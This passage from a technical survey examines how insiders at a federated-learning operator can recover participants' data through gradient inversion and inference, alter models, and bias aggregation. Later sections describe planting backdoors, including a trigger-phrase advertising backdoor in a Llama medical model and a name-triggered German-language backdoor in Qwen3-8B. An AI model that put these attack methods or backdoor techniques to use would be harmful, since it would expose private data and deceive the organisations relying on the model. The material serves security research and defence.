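An insider can also combine the mixtures with the search for matching gradients. Two pictures and all their mixtures lie on one line in the space of possible pictures, three lie on a plane, and so on. With enough mixtures, the insider can identify the line or plane and search only there. For the 16 small pictures above, this reduces the number of unknowns from 49,152 to 240.

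Bouros and Liavas tested several versions of this idea. They measured the results with *LPIPS*, a score of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, rather than by counting recovered pictures. On a network of three fully connected layers and batches of 64 CIFAR-10 pictures, their best version scored 0.14, an older attack that also uses the mixtures scored 0.31, and the plain search scored 0.48. With batches of 256, all the attacks scored close to 0.6. These tests used a variant of ReLU that leaves fewer neurons inactive. With ordinary ReLU and a different set of pictures, the older attack did better on batches of 32 or more, because too few neurons in the second layer were active.

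They also attacked VGG-16, trying to recover the features that enter its first fully connected layer. With 16 pictures and unknown labels, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With known labels, one version still reached 0.96 at 256 pictures. An insider at the warehouse platform could probably recover good features this way, but turning them into pictures is a further step that these scores do not measure.

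The same approach works on text. Language models split text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. The gradients of certain layers are combinations of these lists. If the batch has fewer tokens than each list has numbers, the combinations fill only a small part of the space, and the lists for the participant's tokens must lie in that part. An earlier attack, DAGER, checked whether each token in the vocabulary lay there, but small numerical errors interfered with the check.

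*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a random list of numbers, moves it gradually into the right part of the space and then chooses the nearest token. It measures success by *ROUGE-1*, which is 100% when the recovered tokens are exactly the original ones, in any order.

| Model | Texts in the batch | Tokens per text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, which generates text | 1 | 16 | 98.8% |
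| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 8 | 16 | 92.2% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M, which represents text for search and sorting | 1 | 16 | 90.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 16 | 16 | 60.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 1 | 256 | 64.5% |

The attack does better on the text generator because each of its tokens depends only on the ones before it, so the insider can recover a text from left to right. In the other model, all the tokens depend on one another. With one text of 256 tokens, the attack found many of the right tokens but put most of them in the wrong order.

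These are short texts. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge that the signal fades once the number of tokens approaches the length of the lists, which is at most a few thousand for models of this size. A batch of 32 documents with 500 tokens each would be well beyond that limit, at 16,000 tokens. The attacker must also know the number of texts and the length of each.

### Labels, membership and properties

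An insider may need only the labels, not the pictures. A competitor could use the labels to learn how much of a warehouse's stock is shoes, which may matter a lot more to it than the drawing on a shoe box probably does.

In a classifier with the usual loss function, the last layer's bias gradient for each type of garment is the average probability the model assigned to that type, minus the type's share of the batch. Suppose an untrained model gives each of the five types a probability of about 0.2. If half of the pictures show jackets, the gradient for jackets is about 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The insider knows the 0.2 and can work out the 0.5. If the warehouse computes its first update on all its pictures at once, the insider can work out its whole product mix. Later the calculation is less direct, because the insider has to estimate what the model predicted on pictures they haven't seen.

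Two other attacks try to infer facts about a participant's data. *Membership inference* tries to determine whether the participant trained on a particular record. *Property inference* tries to determine whether the data have some characteristic, which may be unrelated to the model's task. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated both on collaborative training. The attacker was another participant, who normally sees only the combined updates of all the others. An insider at the operator sees each participant's update separately, as the attacker does when there are only two participants, so the two-participant experiments are the best guide to what an insider could do.

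Their membership attack used the layer that turns words into numbers. Words that don't occur in the batch have a gradient of zero there, so the update shows which words do. If these included every word of a known review, the attacker concluded that the review was in the batch. The attack never missed a review that was in the batch, but it also flagged some that weren't. With batches of 32 medical reviews, 92% of the reviews it flagged were in the batch. With batches of 512, only 62% were, because a larger batch contains more words, including all the words of many reviews that are not in it.

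In property inference, the attacker collects examples with and without a property, computes gradients on both groups, and trains a second model to tell the gradients apart. Melis and colleagues tried this on a model trained to recognise gender from photographs. They could tell perfectly which batches contained people in sunglasses, although sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender in those photographs. They could also tell when a particular person's face first appeared in the training data and when it disappeared. Similarly, an insider with a few pictures of a brand's boxes might find out when a warehouse began to stock that brand, even though the shared model only sorts garments by type.

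The attack needs suitable examples, and it doesn't always work. When participants averaged their models after several training steps, Melis and colleagues could detect two people's faces but failed with two others. The results also got worse with more than about a dozen participants, because the other participants' updates hid the target's. This last limit doesn't apply to an insider who reads the updates before the aggregator combines them.

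Since then, research has concentrated on reconstruction, which Guo and colleagues call the most powerful of these attacks. The 2024 work on attribute inference returned to an older question, this time for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Valadi and colleagues write that leaks of attributes, general properties of the data and patterns across rounds still need study where full reconstruction fails. That is a sensible priority, because a failed reconstruction is not evidence that these other attacks would fail.

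### Do these attacks work under realistic conditions?

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues think such decisions need better evidence on when the attack succeeds.

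They therefore tested the search for matching gradients against modern image classifiers, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from one training step, the attacker knew the label, and almost every test used a single picture. They picked the most vulnerable of five pictures and ran 30 attacks on each network. The networks had been trained on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

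| Network | Pictures in the update | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | Rough shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | Almost only noise |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | Faint overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

One extra picture defeated the attack on the most vulnerable network. The scores are only a rough guide, as two reconstructions scored 0.343 and 0.387 but only the second had recognisable shapes. Valadi and colleagues also tested three networks that locate objects in photographs, and none leaked a usable picture under normal training.

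A failed search can mean that the information isn't there or that the search was poor. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved from random noise to the true picture in small steps and checked at each point whether this direction scored better than ten random ones by the search's own measure. For the three object detectors, a random direction scored better 88 to 97% of the time, so the search had almost nothing to guide it. This is much better evidence than a failed attack alone. On ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, in versions adapted to small pictures, the true direction nearly always scored best, but the attack still failed. They suggest that many different pictures match those gradients about equally well.

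They conclude that reconstructing images by this search is improbable in modern, well-tuned systems. Guo and colleagues go further, saying that participants need not worry about current attacks if they use complex networks, large batches and several local training steps, and check the model they receive from the server. Yet *SPEAR++* recovers whole batches without altering the model, as do Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. Differences in the studies' conditions explain most of this disagreement.

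**Architecture** probably matters most. *SPEAR++* needs a fully connected layer with ReLU, and recovers the pictures directly only if that layer comes first. The networks in the table above do not start with such a layer. Both sceptical studies excluded attacks that calculate the data directly, arguing that these usually require a server that tampers with the model. The newer results show that this is no longer a safe reason to exclude them.

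Small design choices also affect whether the attack works. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread of the current batch. This makes the gradient depend on the data in a complicated way, so the search is harder. Valadi and colleagues found that one version of ResNet-18 resisted the attack when it rescaled this way but leaked when it used fixed values instead. Another version, which rescaled at a different point in the network, leaked even in normal training.

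**Batch size** affects each attack differently. The search for matching gradients fails on large pictures with a batch of two, while *SPEAR++* can separate a batch of 150 small pictures if the layer is wide enough. A participant therefore can't pick a safe batch size without knowing which attack its network is vulnerable to.

**Several local steps** hide the individual gradients. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the server then sees only the first and last models, and proposes an attack that approximates the path between them. Guo and colleagues treat local steps as a defence in their own right. In their tests on small pictures, SSIM was between 0.13 and 0.23 when the attacker treated the whole update as one gradient, and between 0.30 and 0.53 when the attacker knew the learning rate, batch size and number of passes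 over the data, and could imitate the training. An insider at the operator normally knows these settings, because the operator supplies the training program.

Other results also suggest that local steps give little protection. *SPEAR++* produced good but imperfect reconstructions for 92% of batches of 150 pictures after 75 local steps, on the network with 4,000 neurons per layer. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested participants who fine-tune only a small part of a large image model. One existing attack was barely weaker after two to eight local steps than after one.

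**The stage of training** also affects the search. Guo and colleagues found the search much less successful on well-trained models, whose gradients differ less from one picture to the next. An insider with access from the first round can use the early updates, unless the participants start with an already well-trained model. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi worked on trained networks too.

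The sceptics are probably right that large modern image classifiers resist the search for matching gradients. If the warehouses use such a network, large batches and several local steps, their pictures are fairly safe from this attack, though their product mix may not be. Valadi and colleagues don't claim more than this. They tested one picture per setting, left out attackers with a good image generator, and warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones that leaked.

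Banks have more reason to worry, because a payment record is a short list of numbers and models for such data often begin with a fully connected layer, where the exact attacks work best. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi included tables of records among their eight benchmarks, and their attack outperformed earlier ones by a wide margin. Valadi and colleagues tested only images and leave open whether their findings apply to other data, including patient records like those in the Swedish project.

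## What more can an insider learn by changing the model participants receive?

An insider who can change the model sent to participants, as well as read their updates, can decide which records each neuron responds to. This can undo much of the mixing of records that an insider who only reads updates cannot control. The attack requires a malicious operator, not merely an honest-but-curious one.

Brightness illustrates the principle. A neuron with ReLU multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and its bias, and responds only if the total is above zero. If all its weights are equal, the total depends only on the picture's average brightness, and the bias sets the brightness at which the neuron starts to respond. Suppose a batch holds three pictures with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A neuron with a threshold of 0.6 responds only to the brightest picture, so dividing its row gradient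 by its bias gradient recovers that picture without the others mixed in. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 responds to the two brightest. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's leaves only the middle picture's contribution, and the same division recovers that picture.

The subtraction works only if the later layers treat the two neurons alike, but the insider sets the parameters of those layers too. The participant's computer works normally, computing a correct gradient for the model it received.

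Early attacks of this kind inserted an extra layer at the front of the network. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that this often fails even without a special defence, because common machine-learning software rejects or ignores parameters for a layer that the participant's copy of the network lacks. Newer attacks therefore keep the agreed architecture and change only its parameter values.

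### Recovering records and confirming that they are right

An attacker can usually see when a photograph has been badly reconstructed, but a badly reconstructed row of tabular data, such as a bank or census record, may look plausible. *No More Guessing* presents an attack that lets the attacker tell accurate reconstructions of such data from inaccurate ones.

The attacker gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold. The thresholds divide the participant's records into slices, and in each round the attacker cuts the occupied slices more finely and picks new random parameters for the last layer. If two records still share a slice, the new parameters change the proportions in which those records are mixed, so the attacker can no longer build the previous round's mixture by combining the current ones. If the attacker can build it, each occupied slice holds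 exactly one record. This test is mathematically guaranteed only if no record in the slice is a combination of the others, and rounding errors can still cause mistakes.

The main test used 2,048 Californian census records and a three-layer, fully connected network that predicts income, with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The participant computed each update in one step on all its records. The attacker had recovered every record after 11 rounds and could confirm them all in the twelfth. An older attack needed 20 rounds, even with its settings tuned to the data. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

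*SPEAR++*, which only reads the updates, already failed on batches of 150 with a first layer of the same width, although on different data.

Taking several local training steps weakens the attack because the thresholds drift during training. In a 30-round test with 1,024 records, the attacker recovered between 25% and 84% of the records, depending on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The confirmation also became less reliable, and in one setting the attack returned about 547 correct records and 138 false ones. These tests used a learning rate of 0.0001, which keeps the drift small, so a participant that trains with a higher learning rate may be better protected.

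The insider needs to control only the model's parameters and to know the range of values that each number in a record can take. The attack does not require a changed architecture or any sample of similar data. An insider at the operator would need write access to the model before it goes out to participants and read access to the target's updates. A storage administrator might have both if the platform keeps the model and the updates in files. The access has to last for a dozen rounds, which is not a great obstacle when the participants are organisations that take part in every round. A developer of the aggregator could automate the procedure.

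The attack gives every first-layer neuron the same weights, so the model's predictions depend on a single number calculated from each record. Such a model can hardly predict well, and a participant that tested it would probably notice.

### Recovering a batch in one round

The cascading attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs only one round. The attacker starts with any neuron that responds to a single record and recovers that record by division, then calculates what it contributed to the other gradients and subtracts it. If another neuron responded to the recovered record and one other, its gradient now reflects only the second record, which the attacker can recover the same way. The attacker repeats this until every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown records.

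Before each subtraction, the attacker has to confirm that the candidate is a real record, because subtracting a false one would corrupt all later results. The attacker checks this with its own copy of the model, where a real record with the right label produces exactly the bias gradients that the participant sent, while a mixture does not.

In the passive version, the attacker sends out an unmodified model and hopes that enough neurons respond to few records. In the active version, the attacker adjusts the first layer's biases to make the cascade less likely to stall. The aim is for many neurons to respond to two records, fewer to three, and so on, in proportions taken from the theory of error-correcting codes. One variant sets the biases from general assumptions about the data. The other sets them using one batch of similar data, which in the tests came from the same collection as the participant's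 records but did not overlap with them.

The table gives the share of the batch recovered by a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons. The sensor records are phone measurements of people's movements.

| Data | Batch size | Passive | Active, no sample data | Active, with sample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 256 | 21.5% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 350 | 13.0% | 69.1% | 98.7% |
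| CIFAR-10 pictures | 600 | 5.5% | 45.7% | 69.0% |
| Sensor records | 300 | 9.1% | 11.0% | 100% |

Changing the model helps an insider most with batches of several hundred. With batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, the passive attack already recovered 99.4%, so an insider would gain almost nothing by taking the extra risk of changing the model.

The sensor records show how much the active attack can depend on sample data. The variant that uses no sample data assumes that the numbers in a record are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hardly depend on one another. That is probably a poor description of sensor readings, and may be an equally poor one of payments. However, a colluding participant or an insider with access to another customer's data could supply a sample.

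The insider recovers unusual records first, because those records activate neurons that few others do. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi trace the cascade step by step on one batch of 256 pictures. It recovered 61, starting with the atypical ones, and then stalled. This is bad for a bank, because its unusual payments may be the ones it most needs to protect.

These results assume that the participant takes a single training step, and the paper leaves extending the attack to several local steps for future work. The paper's abstract describes the passive attacker as observing an honestly trained network, but the passive tests used random starting values in the first layer, so the tests are good evidence about the first round of training and much weaker evidence about later rounds.

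The passive version only requires the insider to read one update. The active version also requires control of the first layer's biases for one round. An administrator could do this by overwriting the model file once, and so could an outsider who breaks in briefly.

### Networks that begin with convolutions

Both attacks need a fully connected first layer, which VGG-16 and most other image classifiers lack. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead attack a fully connected layer deeper in the network. They set its thresholds so that different pictures activate different neurons, recover the features that enter the layer, and then reconstruct the pictures from those features.

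The features alone usually contain too few numbers to determine the picture, and ReLU has already set some of them to zero. Gong and colleagues get around this by relying on how well ordinary pictures compress. In a suitable form, most of the numbers that describe a picture are close to zero, so the attacker looks for the simplest picture that fits the features. The method also works on text and sound. On one measure of closeness to the original, it scored up to seven times as high as earlier attacks. Gong and colleagues report that it stayed effective under five defences, including added noise and secure aggregation.

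The insider again controls only the parameters. The warehouses therefore can't rely on their convolutional network to protect the pictures from an insider who can alter its parameters.

### Making participants write their data into the model

Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, change what the participants' computers are told to do. Instead of the loss alone, the targeted participants lower

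normal loss − γ · (correlation between chosen parameters and the pixels of a private picture)

where γ sets the strength of the attack. Over many rounds, the chosen parameters come to follow the pattern of the picture. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 of them, one for each number in the picture.

Ordinary averaging would blur this pattern, because the other participants' parameters don't contain it. The aggregator therefore keeps the target's values for the chosen parameters and averages only the rest. At the end, the attacker recovers the picture by reading the chosen parameters in the right order and rescaling them to the range of pixel values.

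Li and colleagues simulated ten participants over 100 rounds and targeted one picture from each of five participants. On CIFAR-10, the best setting gave an average pixel error of about 5%. The model's accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 81.2% at every attack strength, so it would not have revealed the attack. They also stored 50 pictures from each of the ten participants, using about 1.5 million of the network's 11.2 million parameters. The error rose to 16%, but accuracy was still 80.9% when they scattered the chosen parameters across the network. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when they placed those parameters together.

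This attack requires the most control because the insider must change both the training program that participants run and the rule the aggregator uses to combine their updates. Of the access paths at the operator, only control over code and releases normally allows both changes.

An insider with that much control might not need such an elaborate method. A program that runs on the warehouse's server and can open the pictures could attach them to the update. Li and colleagues' method hides the theft better because every update keeps its usual size and format. Everyone who receives the finished model also receives the stolen pictures within it. If the insider told a competitor among the participants which parameters to look at, the competitor could read the pictures from its own copy, and the insider would not have to take any files out of the building.

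### The case that detection is enough

Participants can inspect the model they receive, and Wang and Li think this largely protects them from altered models. They argue that a model altered to reveal a great deal cannot also pass for an ordinary one. Changes made by hand leave patterns, such as rows of identical weights or image filters that output the picture unchanged.

The hardest case for this argument is SEER, a 2024 attack. The server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder, so the changes look like the product of normal training, and the attacker can extract one picture from a batch of 512. Wang and Li reply that SEER needs a network that rescales its values using the current batch, which makes each picture's gradient depend on all the others. Many modern networks no longer do this. Several local training steps would also overwrite the attacker's changes, because the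 participant trains for a different goal. They conclude that such attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical systems and that a detector may not be strictly necessary.

They offer one anyway. Before training, the participant takes five trial steps on 128 of its own records and watches the layers that attackers usually target. For each layer it calculates

Z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the current value of a statistic, such as the average weight, and μ and σ are its average and spread over the earlier steps. A very large Z means that something in the model is moving abnormally. The whole procedure takes less than a second.

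Wang and Li give no detection or false-alarm rates. They report scores for one attack, where Z reached almost 100 billion, and for one honest model, where it stayed below 4,000. The gap is enormous, but an older, simpler test catches the same attack. They describe their detector as covering the full range of known attacks, but give no results for it on SEER.

Better evidence comes from Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, who criticise Wang and Li's detector for watching a fixed list of layers. Their own method combines three checks:

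- whether the neurons in a layer are too similar, or their biases suspiciously regular
- whether the new model's loss on the participant's data is much worse than that of the participant's last local model
- whether the gradients have become abnormally small

They tested these checks on four attacks that were supposed to be hard to detect, including SEER and Geminio. In Geminio, the attacker describes the wanted pictures in words. The checks caught every altered model across 22 combinations of attack, data and number of participants, with ten runs of each.

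False alarms were rare in most settings, but in two settings with ten participants they occurred in 34% and 24% of honest rounds. With less sensitive thresholds, both rates fell to about 4% and the alarm still caught nearly all the attacks. At 4%, a participant would still stop training needlessly about eight times in 200 rounds. After enough of these interruptions, staff may start to ignore the alarm.

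### Would the detectors catch the 2026 attacks?

Nobody appears to have run this comparison. Both detectors are from 2025, and the papers on the new attacks do not test them. Gong and colleagues' five defences limit what an update reveals, and none inspects the incoming model. How each attack works still gives some idea of what would happen.

The first of Carletti and colleagues' checks would probably detect the attack in *No More Guessing*, because it measures how similar the neurons' weights are, and the attack gives every neuron in the attacked layer the same weights. An attacker could alter fewer neurons, but this would take more rounds, and how well it would hide the attack is unknown. The attack by Gong and colleagues may also be detectable, because it sets thresholds in a similar way to an attack that the checks did catch.

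The active cascading attack seems harder to detect. Its weights are ordinary random numbers, and only its biases are unusual, though they are neither evenly spaced nor in order. Halfway through training, a random first layer would make the model's loss jump, and the second check should detect this. But the attacker needs only one round, and in the first round participants expect a random model. For a participant's first round, Carletti and colleagues compare the incoming model with a randomly initialised one, but that comparison may show little difference here.

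Inspecting the model cannot reveal the passive cascading attack, because the model is genuine. *FedCVESA* changes the training program, so the obvious checks miss it too. A participant might later notice odd values in the chosen parameters, but no one has tested this either.

Wang and Li's other arguments also apply to fewer attacks than they did in 2025. None of the new attacks depends on rescaling by batch. Running several local steps still helps, but the attacker in *No More Guessing* recovered at least a quarter of the records anyway. Wang and Li's conclusion seems reasonable for the attacks they examined, provided that participants run a detector, but it is too strong as a general statement about malicious operators.

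### Do participants check incoming models?

None of these papers reports how often participants inspect the models they receive. *No More Guessing* assumes that participants apply the parameters without verification, while Carletti and colleagues describe checks that participants could run. Any organisation that can train a model has the resources to run these checks. In Carletti and colleagues' tests, comparing losses on a common image classifier added between one and a few seconds, and the participant has to keep one extra copy of the model.

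A more serious obstacle is that the operator often supplies the software. If the detector is part of the training program that arrives with the model, an employee who can release a new version of the program can also switch off the detector.

Even then the detector offers some protection, because few employees can release software. A storage administrator who overwrites the model file cannot disable a detector that runs on the participant's machine. To guard against developers and release engineers as well, the participant has to get the detector from someone other than the operator, run it outside the operator's program, and refuse new versions of that program until its own staff have read the code. A large bank can do this, but a warehouse that joined the platform because it couldn't build a good model alone would probably have to pay an outside firm or share the work with the other warehouses.

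Participants also need somewhere to report an alarm. In Carletti and colleagues' procedure, the participant stops training and notifies the server, which is sensible if an outsider has tampered with the model in transit. But if the attacker works at the operator, the warning may go straight to the attacker or a close colleague. Telling the other participants is safer, and it lets them compare the models they received. Such a comparison would have exposed the altered model in Carletti and colleagues' tests, because the server sent it only to the chosen victims and sent everyone else the genuine one.

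## How can an insider bias the aggregated model or alter it before delivery?

Some insiders may care more about the model than about the data behind it. A competitor might pay one of the operator's employees to make one warehouse missort its boxes, and a criminal might want a bank's fraud model to let certain payments through. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) point out in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* that an outsourced operator has little long-term stake in the model's quality because it does not own the model. They suggest that the operator might skip updates to save computing time, or sabotage them to help one institution against its rivals.

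### Changing the average

Take one parameter and four warehouses:

| Warehouse | Pictures | Local value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.60 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.40 |
| D | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The honest average is 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.3 · 0.60 + 0.2 · 0.40 + 0.1 · 1.00 = 0.56. An insider who controls the aggregator can move it in several ways:

| What the insider does | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves out D | 0.511 |
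| Records D's picture count as 100 | 0.516 |
| Records D's picture count as 35,000 | 0.90 |
| Selects only B and D for the round | 0.70 |
| Adds an invented warehouse with 10,000 pictures and the value 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Overwrites the result | Any value |

Recording D's count as 100 has almost the same effect as leaving D out, but D still appears on the list of participants. The platform normally selects participants, so a skewed selection may not look suspicious. Some aggregation rules also discard updates that differ a lot from the rest, to protect against dishonest participants. D's value is far from the others, so an insider who dropped it could claim to be following such a rule.

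Fake participants can do serious damage in large systems. In one experiment in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), adding 53 fake participants to 1,000 genuine ones lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% to 60%, and adding 112 lowered it to 44%. An outsider has to register each fake participant and keep it running, whereas an insider can add rows to the aggregator's list. Four warehouses that know each other would notice a fifth name on a published list, but the list the aggregator uses may not be the published one.

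Changing the average to 0.90 is harder for a dishonest participant than for the insider, who can write that value directly. To do it through its own value, D would have to submit 4.40, because 0.46 + 0.1 · 4.40 = 0.90. An honest aggregator could easily spot this, since the other values lie between 0.40 and 0.60. D could instead claim to have 35,000 pictures, but the aggregator could question that too.

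Participants can still do harm if nobody checks their updates. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one dishonest participant in a single round gave the shared model a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, and the backdoor worked every time. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a lone attacker had very little success and the effect lasted only a few rounds, but coalitions of at least 10% of participants succeeded. A common defence is to shrink any update that exceeds a maximum size, which would reduce D's 4.40.

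The aggregator runs that defence and most others. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks by participants, assumes a trustworthy server that sees every update. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes the aggregator as an "incorruptible third party". These assumptions are reasonable for studying dishonest participants, but defences built on them do not protect against an insider at the aggregator, who can switch them off or apply them selectively.

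### Why participants cannot recompute the average

Suppose D receives 0.511 and wants to know whether the aggregator included its update. D knows its own value and picture count, and the operator may have told it that the warehouses hold 10,000 pictures in total. If the aggregator was honest, then

0.511 = 0.1 · 1.00 + 0.9 · (average of the other three)

so the average of the others must be about 0.457. That is a perfectly plausible value. The true average of the others is 0.511, but D has no way to know this. If the insider had written 0.90 instead, D would have concluded that the others averaged 0.889, which is also possible. Whatever D receives, some set of values at the other warehouses would explain it.

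The same holds for each of the millions of parameters. D might find it strange if many of the implied values were far from its own, but warehouses with different stock should produce different local models.

The four warehouses could check the result by sharing their updates and picture counts with one another. But each could then attack its competitors' updates with gradient inversion, and they would no longer need the operator, since any of them could compute the average in seconds. The operator is there largely to keep the participants from seeing one another's updates, which also prevents them from checking its work. The operator is therefore the weak point, even if its staff are no less honest than the participants', because nobody outside it can check its program's result, whereas the program can compare all the participants' updates for mistakes and attacks.

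Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the aggregator, but Qin and colleagues note that a server can still silently omit or tamper with them. Participants need additional evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that the aggregator computed the sum correctly.

### What accuracy tests miss

Participants can test the model they receive on their own examples. This works well for detecting crude sabotage, which lowers accuracy on everything, but damage confined to a few cases may hardly affect the overall score. If 5% of the test pictures show bags and accuracy on those pictures falls from 90% to 10%, overall accuracy drops by only four points.

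Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, showed how an attacker can cause such damage merely by dropping updates. Their attacker sits on the network between the participants and the server. It first watches some rounds and uses a sample of the targeted type of example to calculate, for each participant,

(loss before the participant's update) − (loss after it)

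A large difference means the participant teaches the model a lot about this type. In every later round, the attacker blocks the participants with the highest average difference.

One test had 60 participants and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes. Fifteen of the participants had images of the targeted garment. The results below are for an attacker who can read each update separately, as an insider at the aggregator can.

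| Participants dropped | Accuracy on the targeted garment |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 15 | 0% |
| 15 chosen at random | 50% |

In tests of this attacker, the model's overall accuracy fell by only 3.88% on average. In a text-classification task, dropping five participants cut accuracy on one topic from 87% to 17%.

Severi and colleagues also propose a defence in which the server uses the same calculation to identify the most useful participants and selects them more often. This worked very well against an attacker on the network, but an insider at the server would also control the defence and could use its list of useful participants to decide whom to drop.

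If only warehouse D stocks bags, an insider doesn't need the calculation. D would probably notice that the aggregated model is bad at bags, but it could attribute this to being the smallest of the four. The other warehouses have no bags to test the model on. This is a serious problem for banks. In the payment-fraud trial by NVIDIA and its partners, the shared model helped mainly by catching types of fraud missing from a bank's own data. If an insider leaves out the only bank that has seen a certain type of fraud, the other banks lose protection against it and have no examples that would reveal the loss.

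Backdoors are even harder to find by testing. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats them as its main threat because they can achieve the attacker's goal without much loss in normal performance. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a trigger made of a few pixels in the corner of a picture. A warehouse could test the model on a million ordinary pictures without including that trigger.

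Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that inspecting the training data may not reveal a backdoor. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. The classifier also saw correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, it classified them as 7s only 9.8% of the time. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, and the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made this mistake.

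The likely reason is that the clean pictures provide a contrast. Before they were added, every 0 in the training data was labelled 7, so the patch gave the classifier no extra information. Afterwards, only the patch separated the 0s labelled 7 from the other 0s. Clarke and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. They trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers in which the user was called Michael. A copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer everything in German, but the lists contained no German words. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user mentioned the name Michael, and never when the user gave another name or none.

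These experiments studied training data in small models and involved no tampering by an aggregator. They apply most directly to platforms where participants upload their datasets. On such a platform, someone who suspected a batch of pictures might train a model on that batch alone and find nothing wrong, even though mixing it with the other warehouses' pictures would create a backdoor. The experiments did not test whether averaging separately trained models has the same effect.

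### Experiments with a dishonest server

Many papers describe the threat of a dishonest aggregator without testing what it could achieve. Kalapaaking and colleagues describe this threat for the warehouses in a few sentences. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that an aggregator may bias the model, ignore some participants or insert backdoors. *PRoVeFL* (2026) assumes that servers may drop or alter updates and return incorrect models. Fewer papers test tampering by the server itself, but their experiments show that it works.

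*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant paper, and it describes threats from the server as underexplored. In its example, a group of institutions jointly trains a language model to answer medical questions, and an outside company pays the operator to insert advertising. When a question contains a trigger phrase, such as a request to suggest a clinic, the model is meant to answer properly but also recommend the company's clinic. Otherwise it is meant to behave normally.

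The server waits until training ends because later updates from honest participants would weaken a backdoor inserted earlier. It then trains the aggregated model a little further on its own examples and delivers the result. In a first test with four participants and Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, the server used 200 examples, 10% of which contained the trigger. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

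| Source of the server's examples | Success with the trigger | Score of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | – | 7.69 |
| Questions and answers written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| Data like the participants' own | 95% | 7.47 |

The server can insert the backdoor with invented examples, but the participants would notice that the model had become much worse. To hide the change, the server needs data like theirs. Zhu and colleagues obtain such data by gradient inversion. They recover words from the participants' updates, have another language model turn these into complete questions and answers, and add the trigger and the advertisement to some of them. Recovering data from 5 to 20% of the updates was enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time, with little loss in performance on ordinary questions.

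Leaked data therefore also help an insider bias the model, because they make a better backdoor. On a platform that receives whole datasets, the insider can skip the inversion. A server that retrains the averaged model before delivering it is malicious in the usual sense, although Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as protocol-compliant. In their scenario, the operator itself cheats. An employee with read access to the updates and write access to the model could do the same by copying the updates, retraining the model on another computer and replacing the finished file.

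*WAFFLE* showed in 2020 that a server can hide behaviour in a model without any participant data. Tekgul and colleagues did this so that the model's owner could prove ownership if a participant stole it. After each round, the server trained the aggregated model to give chosen labels to a secret set of images made of noise and simple patterns. This lowered accuracy by 0.17% and increased computation by 3.2%. One of the networks they used was VGG-16, which was also the classifier in the warehouse experiments. The secret images look nothing like real inputs, so this is weaker than a backdoor that affects ordinary pictures.

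Tekgul and colleagues repeated the training every round because hidden behaviour added only at the start soon disappeared. They also note that behaviour added only at the end does not survive further training well. Participants who keep training the delivered model on their own data may therefore weaken a last-minute backdoor, but they can't tell whether they have removed it.

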